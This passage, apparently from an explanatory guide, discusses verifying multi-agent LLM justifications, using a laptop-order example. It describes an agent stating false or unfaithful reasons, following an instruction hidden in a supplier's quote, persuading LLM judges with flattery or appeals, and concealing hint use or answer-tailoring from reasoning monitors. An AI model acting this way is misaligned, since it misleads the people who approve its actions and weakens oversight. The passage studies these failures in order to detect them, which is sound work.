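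The proposer supplies A and any arguments needed to defend it, and anyone else can supply attacks. The checker then works out which arguments to accept, and the result depends on the standard it uses. Under grounded semantics, the most cautious of the usual standards, it accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In this example, it accepts C, rejects B, and accepts A.

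The standards give different results when two arguments attack each other. Suppose one record shows that the supplier extended the quote, another shows that it refused, and there is no other reason to prefer either record. Grounded semantics accepts neither, so B is undefeated and A fails. Preferred semantics looks for the largest sets whose arguments don't attack each other and which counterattack every attacker. Here there are two such sets, one for each record, and A belongs to one of them. A checker that accepts any argument in at least one preferred set will approve the order whenever there is one coherent case for it, which is too lenient if the purchasing agent gains from approvals.

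The choice also affects the amount of computation. A program can work out the grounded set in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately as arguments are added. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred set is NP-complete. Every known method can take exponential time in bad cases, although a program can quickly confirm a correct answer when given one. Deciding whether an argument belongs to all preferred sets is harder still. It is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, one level above NP and coNP.

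A designer who needs the lenient standard can leave the search to the proposer. The purchasing agent submits a set of arguments that includes A, and the budget agent only has to confirm that no member attacks another and that the set attacks every argument that attacks it. Nobody knows of a similarly short certificate for membership in all preferred sets. The difficulty of checking matters little for a single laptop order, because a computer can try all 1,024 subsets of ten arguments, but it would matter in a dispute among dozens of agents with hundreds of claims.

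A pass means that the argument survived the objections somebody raised. If every participating agent gains from the approval, there may be no objections, and A passes even if the quote expired a month ago.

### Proofs that travel with the request

The main idea of proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, is to leave the search to the proposer. Suppose a computer has to run a program from a stranger. It publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may only touch its own memory, and the stranger sends the program along with a proof that it follows this policy. The receiver works out from the program what the proof has to show, then checks the proof line by line. It doesn't need to trust the stranger or know how the program was written. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the receiver rejects it, or the proof still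 fits and the program still follows the policy. After one check, the receiver can run the program any number of times without monitoring it.

Andrew Appel and Edward Felten applied the same idea to access requests in their 1999 paper *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, an approach later called proof-carrying authorization. A client that wants access sends a proof, built from signed certificates, that the rules allow it. Appel and Felten's logic is so expressive that no algorithm can always decide whether a proof exists, so a server could not be guaranteed to find one. Checking a proof is still simple, so the client must send the proof for the server to check.

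For the laptops, the purchasing agent might hold two certificates. In one, the finance director declares that the procurement office decides which suppliers the company approves. In the other, the procurement office approves supplier 207. Together, the certificates prove that the company approves supplier 207. To check this proof, the budget agent verifies two signatures and one step of reasoning, and doesn't have to know how the company delegates its decisions.

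Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. In first-order logic, no algorithm can always tell whether a proof exists, but a checker only has to confirm that each line of a supplied proof is a premise or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. This work grows with the length of the proof, and some proofs are so long that checking them still takes a lot of computation.

A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee of validity, but it does not guarantee that the premises are true. The procurement office may have approved a fraudulent supplier, and a program proven to access only its own memory may still compute the wrong answer. A proof that the order follows the company's written rules would not reveal the mistyped quote, the common owner or the missing warranty.

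### Turning an agent's prose into formal claims

LLM agents usually justify themselves in prose, which none of these checkers can parse. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an agent answers a question about code and explains its answer. An LLM then translates the explanation into facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as "the value of x at line 4 flows to y at line 9". Finally, a program in Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and if-then rules, tests whether the facts support the answer.

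The first test used 20 real bugs in which a program read an uninitialized variable. The agent explained each bug five times, and human readers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker verified only 18 of those 88, usually because the LLM left out facts from the explanation when translating it. When the researchers ran the translation five times and merged the results, the checker verified 36 of the 88, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs.

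To pass, an explanation needs a chain of facts from the variable without a value to the place where the program uses it. Merging is risky because extra facts, even invented ones, can complete such a chain but never break it. Sistla and colleagues leave comparing the facts with the code to future work, so a pass means only that the agent's claims, as translated, support its conclusion. They report that no invalid explanation passed, which is encouraging, but only 12 of the 100 were invalid.

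In the second test, the agent had to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the checker caught 6 of the errors. In one of the caught errors, the first piece of code called a function named has_value and the second called one named IsEmpty. The agent assumed, from common programming habits, that one was the opposite of the other. The checker treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the claim.

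This strictness also led the checker to reject three correct answers, including one where a programmer had only replaced a "switch" statement with an equivalent chain of "if" statements. The published tables imply that it returned "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs, although 8 pairs were equivalent. A program that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors. The checker improves on such a program only by approving some pairs as equivalent. It approved three, and all three were equivalent. Rejecting equivalent pairs is a better mistake than approving different ones when a wrong approval would have serious consequences, but three approvals are too few to establish how reliable the checker is. The researchers had also picked 15 of the 20 pairs because their vocabulary could describe them.

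### Writing the checks before the work

In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) avoid translating prose by writing the checks first. In their system, VeriMAP, a strong LLM acts as planner. It divides a task into subtasks, names each one's inputs and outputs, and writes tests that the output must pass. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are prose criteria for an LLM to apply. A cheaper LLM does the subtask. If its output fails any test, it receives the error message and tries again, up to three attempts by default. If the output still fails, the planner writes a new plan.

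One of their examples asks for a value of x that never solves the equation

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever a is. The worker solved for a, saw that the denominator was zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and offered both. But putting x = 2 into the equation gives 16 = 0, which is never true, whereas x = −2 gives 0 = 0, which is always true. Only 2 is correct. A comparison system, in which an LLM checked each step against its instructions, accepted both values. One of VeriMAP's Python tests caught the error, and the worker corrected it.

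With GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the worker, VeriMAP had the highest accuracy on all five benchmarks, but some of the margins were small. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, it solved 40.5 percent, compared with 36.5 percent for GPT-4.1 working alone with tools, a lead of about three of the 74 tasks. On olympiad mathematics, the scores were 41.2 and 40.8 percent. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 9.8 points on olympiad problems, but that result used a different planner, OpenAI's o3.

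The error rates are more informative for someone choosing a checker. Xu and colleagues count false passes (wrong answers that the tests accepted) and false alarms (correct answers that they rejected). These figures appear to be shares of all tasks, because on several benchmarks the false passes and the correct answers add up to almost exactly 100 percent. If so, the tests performed very differently on code and on mathematics. On BigCodeBench-Hard, about 59 percent of VeriMAP's answers were wrong and 23 percent were false passes, so the tests caught more than half of the wrong programs. The comparison system's LLM checker caught none. But VeriMAP's tests also raised false alarms on 22 percent of the tasks, rejecting about half of its correct programs.

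On the olympiad problems, 59 percent of the answers were wrong, and the tests accepted more than nine in ten of these, so false passes made up 55 percent of all tasks. This is probably because a planner can't write down the answer to a problem it hasn't solved, whereas it can often specify in advance what a piece of code should do with a given input. The planner can test that an answer is a number, but most wrong answers pass that test.

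VeriMAP did worst on questions that required combining several news articles. With o3 as the planner, it answered 55.8 percent correctly, while the comparison system answered 65.8 percent correctly. With Claude Sonnet 4, the scores were 64.6 and 79.0 percent. The planner could rarely write Python tests for these questions. It wrote about one for every four questions, but more than seven prose criteria per question, so another LLM did most of the checking.

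## Free-text justifications checked by another model

The purchasing agent's form had no field for the warranty, so the agent could have mentioned it only in free text. Designers keep free text so that agents can give reasons nobody foresaw when writing the form. They usually have another language model check the text.

Suppose the purchasing agent attaches this paragraph to its order:

> Supplier 207 is on the approved list and quoted $1,150 per laptop, the lower of two quotes. The price includes delivery and a three-year warranty. The total of $46,000 is $4,000 under the limit, and buying a single model will make support easier.

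The warranty claim is false. The supplier charges $120 per laptop for the warranty on a separate line of its quote, which brings the order to $50,800 and over the limit. The other supplier's price of $1,210 includes the warranty, so its laptops would have cost $48,400 in total. An LLM judge that reads only the paragraph cannot detect the error, because the sentences are consistent and the arithmetic is right. Anyone who checks the warranty line in the quote will quickly find it.

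In the simplest arrangement, a judge reads the reasoning and accepts or rejects it. A second model can also solve the task again from the same quotes, and the validator can compare the two results. Several agents can criticise one another's reasoning before they settle on an answer, or an auditor can read only the passages where their reasoning differs.

### Agents that criticise one another

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that criticism helps. On four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, a single small model that answered repeatedly and voted among its own answers averaged 53.2 percent, while agents that debated before voting averaged 56.3 percent.

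Criticism can also lead agents to abandon a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to estimate the probability of an outcome. In one of its case studies, a correct minority view was dropped after the other agents criticized it. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. In the purchasing system, an agent that suspects a separate warranty charge might drop its objection because two others assume the warranty is included.

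### Auditing only the points of disagreement

Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor for cases in which most of the agents are wrong but at least one is right. It works on the agents' finished reasoning:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps, ideally with one claim or calculation in each.
2. It builds a tree from these steps. A program turns each step into a vector and compares it with the steps already at that point in the tree. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the step joins an existing branch, and otherwise it starts a new one. Agents that make the same argument in different words therefore share a branch.
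3. Wherever the tree splits, it assembles a packet containing the shared steps before the split, the next few steps on each branch, and the number of agents on each.
4. An LLM auditor picks a branch. It considers whether the facts and arithmetic are right, whether the logic holds, whether the branch respects the conditions of the problem, whether its assumptions are reasonable, and whether it is concise. The system then follows that branch to the next split, and so on to an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

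One example asks how many pizzas to buy for six friends who each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the answer is 36/12 + 24/8 = 6. One agent added the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas. Another counted Kate, who wasn't eating, as a seventh person. A vote produced a wrong answer, but the auditor caught each error at the split where it appeared.

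Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on splits where one branch led to the known right answer and another to a wrong one. They varied which branch had more supporters, so the auditor could not succeed by following the majority.

| How the system picks an answer | Average accuracy on four benchmarks (%) | MuSiQue (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.3 | 29.8 | 59.9 | none |
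| LLM judge | 55.9 | 30.5 | 58.5 | 1,762 |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | – | 32.3 | 60.9 | – |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 59.9 | 34.2 | 63.4 | 973 |
| A model solves the task again | – | – | – | 2,046 |

The four-benchmark averages are for agents that debate. Across four ways of organising the agents, AgentAuditor beat voting by about 3.2 percentage points, while the LLM judge did roughly as well as voting. Part of that lead probably comes from training the auditor. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the auditor gained 3.5 points with training but only 1.1 without it. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it gained 4.4 points with training and 2.5 without.

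The largest differences are on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for solving the problem again and 7 percent for the judge. Where the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for solving again and 90 percent for the judge. But a judge with those success rates could score at most about 77 percent on GSM8K overall, and Yang and colleagues report about 83 percent. The success rates probably come from a different set-up than the overall score, and the 7 percent may make ordinary judges look worse than they are.

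AgentAuditor uses fewer tokens than the judge mainly because its input is shorter, at 868 tokens per sample compared with 1,698. Its output is slightly longer, at 105 tokens compared with 64. If a provider charges four times as much for output as for input, the saving falls from 45 percent to 34 percent. These counts leave out the agents' own reasoning, which adds to the bill whichever method the system uses.

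Since AgentAuditor only chooses among existing answers, it can't help when every agent is wrong. Every agent was wrong in 83 percent of voting errors on MuSiQue and 76 percent on TriviaQA. When all three agents agreed on MuSiQue, there was no disagreement to audit, yet they were right only 38 percent of the time. The gains also shrink as the agents improve. With the strongest model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, voting already scored 92 to 94 percent on GSM8K, and AgentAuditor added less than one percentage point.

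### Auditing an agent's steps before it acts

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has an agent audit its own reasoning before it acts on a conclusion or stores it in memory. The method, SAVER, prompts one LLM to reason in four styles, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence. It then picks two of the four arguments, favouring good ones that differ in structure, and checks them for six kinds of fault. The examples below are invented.

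| Fault | Example from a laptop order |
|---|---|
| Missing assumption | The order costs $46,000 (if the warranty is free) |
| Invalid precondition | The bulk discount applies (though it starts at 50 laptops) |
| Unjustified inference | Similar laptops come with a warranty, so this one does |
| Circular reasoning | The order complies because it breaks no rules |
| Contradiction | Delivery is free in one sentence and costs $20 in another |
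| Overgeneralization | The supplier delivered on time in May, so it always will |

For each fault, the auditor records the step where it occurs, the evidence, and a test that a repair must pass. The LLM rewrites only the faulty steps, and the audit runs again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the agent had to give an arena's seating capacity and guessed 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The auditor flagged the guess as an unjustified inference, and the repair replaced it with a number from a source.

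The audit found no faults in 81 percent of SAVER's final arguments with the small model Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions also require combining several facts. It found none in 25 percent of the arguments from ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 37 percent of those from debate. But the answers hardly improved. SAVER got 43.7 percent exactly right, debate got 43.1 percent, and SAVER without the audit got 43.8 percent.

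Yuan and colleagues used the same audit procedure to improve the arguments and to score them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from edits that help an argument pass this particular audit, and an independent reader would be a better test. Their faithfulness measure covers whether the available evidence supports each step, not whether those steps produced the decision. They acknowledge that generating several arguments and auditing them repeatedly takes more computation than a single pass.

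SAVER could catch the warranty error if the auditor had the quote and noticed that it didn't support the claim. Without the quote, the auditor would have to flag the claim on general grounds, which the model that wrote the claim is unlikely to do.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A different model may be no better at catching false justifications. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an LLM judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. If the purchasing agent and the judge both assume that business laptops come with a warranty, the judge will accept the false sentence.

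A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

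The researchers asked judges to pick the better answer in pairs with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged about 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, with nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

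There is only weak evidence that a judge from another company makes more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. A majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent. On a second dataset, on safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 percent.

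Small judges make many mistakes, so it seems better to treat their disagreement as a reason to open the records than to give them an equal vote. Using a different type of model may not remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

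### Judges that reward fluent or persuasive text

Presentation can raise a judge's opinion of an argument without making the argument better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. An unbiased judge would have called each pair a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge preferred formatting exceeded the share in which it preferred plain prose by 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The bias towards whichever answer came first, which earlier studies had emphasised, had almost disappeared.

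A confident tone can have the same effect. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six LLM reviewers compare rewrites of the same scientific papers. Five of them significantly preferred the version in confident, native-sounding English to the one in hesitant, non-native English, by ratios of up to 9.1 to 1. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges also favoured answers labelled as new over ones labelled as old, and answers labelled as human over ones labelled as an LLM's. A designer can remove formatting and labels before the judge reads a justification, but removing a confident tone is harder.

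Good style and false claims often occur together. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes LLMs that sat the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee rated their style and language very highly, and some of the text was nearly indistinguishable from a professional's. But the models also cited statutes that do not exist, an error that looking up the citations would have exposed.

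An agent that gains from approvals can also word its justifications to sway the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of persuasion by adding irrelevant sentences to mathematical solutions with deliberate errors. Some flattered the judge, some cited an unnamed expert, and some claimed that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. All 14 judges were susceptible, and larger models were not much more resistant. Appeals to the judge's past decisions had the strongest effect, raising scores by 3.6 percent on average in the cases where they worked. The largest increase among the published scores was 8 percent, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Appeals to pity often backfired. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, they lowered scores on all six benchmarks.

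These increases are small, and the scores before any persuasion are arguably more worrying. Qwen 2.5 72B scored incorrect solutions an average of 2.6 to 3.6 out of 5, depending on the benchmark. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but a validator with a pass mark of 3 would have accepted many of them even without persuasion. The judge models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain.

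Prompts meant to counter persuasion only partly reduced its effect. Asking narrower questions has better support, but the evidence comes from predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which is a different task from catching a false statement about a warranty. Soumik had judges score five criteria, reason step by step, and compare each pair of answers twice with the order reversed, recording a tie if the two verdicts differed. This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but required a second call for each pair. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

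### How often verification is what fails

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied why runs of seven multi-agent frameworks failed. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three categories. In the current version, based on 1,642 runs, verification failures make up 23.5 percent of all failures. Runs that ended too early account for 6.2 percentage points of that total, missing or incomplete checks for 8.2, and incorrect checks for 9.1. An earlier version gave 21.3 percent, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes that figure.

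Verification is the smallest of the three failure categories, although Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, calls it the largest. The others cover faults in how people specified or designed the system and misalignment between its agents. Verification's share of failures probably understates what better checking could achieve, because a good final check can also catch errors that began as a misunderstanding between agents. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, and that adding a check against the task's overall objective improved success by 15.6 percent.

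The percentages may not apply to agents that belong to different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST runs came from systems whose agents shared a workspace. Agents that keep their information private can fail in ways that MAST doesn't list, for instance by never discovering that another agent has an ability they need.

### Giving the checker something to compare

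Meiklejohn argues that a check is stronger when it uses a different medium from the work. The coding agent in Cursor, a commercial programming tool, writes the code for a page, takes a screenshot and compares the screenshot with what the user wanted. The agent is checking its own work, but a misplaced button is easier to see in the picture than in the code. Meiklejohn gives examples but no measurements. VeriMAP's results on programming tasks fit the argument, since its tests caught many wrong programs whereas an LLM checker caught none.

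A judge may not use the record it is given. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that compare two answers about an image, and found that they often favoured the more informative answer over the correct one. The models' accuracy was above 65 percent when the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32 percent of cases, but fell to slightly above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50 percent. A designer should therefore make the judge return the evidence along with its verdict.

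For the laptop order, the budget agent could have an LLM list each factual claim in the paragraph and the record that should support it. A program then looks up the values. For the warranty claim, it reads the warranty line of the quote, finds $120, and rejects the order. The paragraph's tone doesn't affect this lookup. No record supports the claim that a single model will make support easier, so the budget agent should give that claim no weight or pass it to a person.

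The LLM may leave a claim off its list, as happened when LLMs translated explanations of code into formal facts. The purchasing agent could also have left the warranty out of the paragraph, so there would have been no false sentence to check. The budget agent therefore needs to ask at least one question that doesn't depend on the paragraph, such as what 40 laptops will cost the company in total, including delivery and warranty.

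## Testing whether a justification states the real reasons

The purchasing agent orders from Supplier 207 only because it comes first in the company's catalogue, but reports that it chose the cheaper of two quotes. Both quotes are genuine, the warranty is included this time, and the total is under the limit. The order passes the form, a formal proof and an LLM judge with access to the files, because these checks compare statements with records and don't test whether price affected the choice.

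### When the real reason matters

This order complies with the rules whatever the purchasing agent's reason was, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether the justification states the real one. Checking compliance takes much less work than finding out why an LLM did something, so a designer who only needs verdicts on single actions can reasonably check only the facts.

Some rules, however, restrict the reasons for a decision. If the company used the same agents to rank job applicants, it might be allowed to reject someone for lacking a qualification but not for her age. Even if she lacks the qualification, the rejection may still break the rule if the agent would have accepted a younger applicant who also lacked it.

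The real reason also matters for detecting intent and assigning blame. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in the supplier's quote and an agent that picks the first name in the catalogue can place the same order and justify it with the same true statements, but only the agent following the hidden instruction is likely to do other things the supplier asks. If supplier 207 turns out to be overpriced next month, a manager who believes the stated reason will look for a fault in the price comparison, when the cause is that the agent picked the first name in the catalogue.

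Real reasons are arguably also worth requiring everywhere, because written rules have gaps. For example, the company's form once had no field for the warranty. An agent trying to keep the total cost down would probably have noticed the extra charge, but one that takes the first name would not.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), however, argues that most safety work does not need a complete account of a model's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers) as a scratchpad that may reveal what an investigator is looking for, even if it leaves things out. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) raises the opposing worry that people read the scratchpad as an explanation. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret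 the model.

### Changing the input

The most direct test is to change one thing about the case and run the agent again. The company could run the laptop order 30 times and count how often the agent picks supplier 207. It could then move 207 to the bottom of the catalogue without changing the prices and run the order 30 more times. If the count falls from 28 to 4, position accounts for most of the choices, and an explanation that mentions only price is unfaithful. The score is the change in how often the behaviour occurs, here 80 percentage points. The company should also swap the two prices, since an agent that compares quotes would then switch suppliers.

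The repeated runs are necessary because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, so comparing one run before the change with one after it proves little.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated these experiments in a pipeline called CHIVE. An LLM reads another model's responses, picks out something surprising, and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. After an edit renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake. Each investigation costs $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with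 a cheaper model. AXIS applies the same idea in a simulator by removing vehicles from driving scenes.

The test finds only causes that somebody thinks to change. An edit can also change more than the tester intended. Moving supplier 207 to the bottom of the catalogue puts another supplier at the top, so a drop in orders could mean the agent prefers the first entry or avoids the last one. Karvonen and colleagues filter out experiments that an LLM judge considers confounded. They also rely only on the measured changes in behaviour, because the investigator's explanations of those changes are often partly wrong.

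A tester who has no idea what caused a decision can ask two questions whose correct answers can't both be yes, such as whether supplier 207 is cheaper than its rival and whether the rival is cheaper than supplier 207. If a model answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, its arguments probably didn't produce its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on standard benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

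### Planting a hint

The tester can also supply a cause for the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it. The usual score is the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

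Anthropic tested its reasoning models this way in 2025. As METR describes it, the researchers gave Claude a hard question and a clue, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was A, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the clue when the answer relied on it. They found unfaithful reasoning, and METR got the same result, within the margin of error, when it repeated the Claude 3.7 Sonnet test. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes related work by Chen and colleagues, who found that leading reasoning models seldom revealed hints that had clearly influenced them.

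METR objected that these clues were too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect its reasoning to mention the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required doing a calculation or solving a puzzle, and paired them with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve on their own. It also distinguished a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, from a relaxed one, which requires only that it show every major step. A model that works out 7 + 8 × 2 in full but claims to have seen the numbers in a dream meets only the relaxed standard.

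Among 21,272 runs in which the model had to write out its reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. A separate LLM that read the reasoning detected 99.3 percent of clue use, even though the reasoning often failed the strict standard. It also wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of honest solutions, so if cheating were rare, most of its flags would be wrong. For example, if 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them and flag about 376 honest ones.

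These results suggest that some motives are much easier to find in an agent's reasoning than others. Taking the first supplier in a catalogue requires no thought, so the purchasing agent could do it without writing it down. Splitting an order across three weeks to stay under a limit requires planning, which is more likely to appear in its reasoning.

METR's result has limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have led the models to mention the clues more often. The models also date from 2025, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its newer model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

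Models may also acknowledge a hint more often when it seems harmful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but less than 2 percent of helpful ones. A company that tests its purchasing agent only with harmful hints could therefore overestimate how often the agent acknowledges hints in general.

Agents receive much of their information from tools, and hints that arrive this way seem harder to trace. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them signs of the user's own views. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and consisted of either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.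 The score is

U = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that match the user's view and V is the share of matching answers whose reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer. If half the answers match and the reasoning admits the tailoring in 60 percent of those, U is 20 percent.

U was higher for tool results than for user messages on all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points and did not reliably close it. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models, but on four of those mainly because the models became less open about views in the user's message.

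Some of this apparent concealment may be coincidence. The researchers ran each scenario with views on both sides, so a model that ignored the user but always took a side would match the user's view half the time, and the overall match rates were between 43 and 58 percent. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had stayed uncommitted without the hint, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. If views in tool results influence the answers less, more of the matches there are accidental and the model has no tailoring to admit, which could account for part of the gap.

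### Comparing and editing the reasoning

A model can mention a reason without using it. Before changing anything, a tester can check whether the decision stated in the reasoning matches the agent's action, provided the stated decision is identified correctly. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), LLM agents played poker. When a program searched Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the stated decision and the action seemed to differ 26.4 percent of the time. When the agent wrote its decision on a labelled line, they differed 0.7 percent of the time. The phrase search had often picked up moves that the agent considered and rejected.

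The larger problem was that the agent's decisions did not always follow from its stated reasoning. In one hand, it estimated its chance of winning at 42 percent and the chance it needed at 16.7 percent. It wrote down a rule under which it should raise, then decided to call because its hand was "marginal". The agent misapplied its rule in this way in a third of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyse, and nearly always erred towards caution. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of all decisions. Something other than the stated rule was evidently influencing the agent. A program could detect such mismatches because the estimates, the rule and the decision were in separate fields.

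Passing this comparison doesn't show that the reasoning produced the decision, since the agent may have decided first and written a consistent argument afterwards. Testing that requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the decision changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. The test's score is the share of edits that should change the answer but don't, and a high score suggests that the answer depends little on the written reasoning.

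Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent and let it continue. The answer stayed nearly the same in 77 percent of the 30 traces he audited. He also reports rates of 92 percent for general knowledge, 96 percent for science and 20 percent for mathematics, although these can't all come from the same 30 traces. Khanzadeh calls the unaffected reasoning "theater", but he also found that the agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. If someone inserts "supplier 207 is the more expensive one" into the purchasing agent's reasoning, and the agent rechecks the quotes and rejects the claim, this test would count the agent as unfaithful even though it did what the company wants.

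One safeguard is to include a harmless edit for comparison. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) runs each task in its original form, with one intermediate value changed, and with a rewording that keeps the meaning. The answer should change with the value but not with the rewording. If it changes in both cases, the model is reacting to edits in general. The method also scores traces with wrong answers, because scoring only those with correct answers may misjudge how the agent behaves when it fails.

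When a model's reasoning is structured, it is clearer how its decision should respond to an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a checklist or similar structure fully determines the decision. For example, a list of true-or-false items determines the grade of a chemistry answer, so changing an item should change the grade. The paper measures how often the decision matched the model's own list, and how often it matched both before and after the list was edited. Across 12 models, the second figure was lower by about 20 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks and by 7 on the fourth.

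The worst case was a task in which models traced a short program step by step and then predicted its output. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its own trace 74 percent of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16 percent of the time. It could probably work out the output from the program itself and had no need of the trace. The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. A manager who corrects a line in the purchasing agent's checklist therefore can't assume that the decision will follow. (The corrected cases were ones the model had already got wrong, so they may simply have been harder.)

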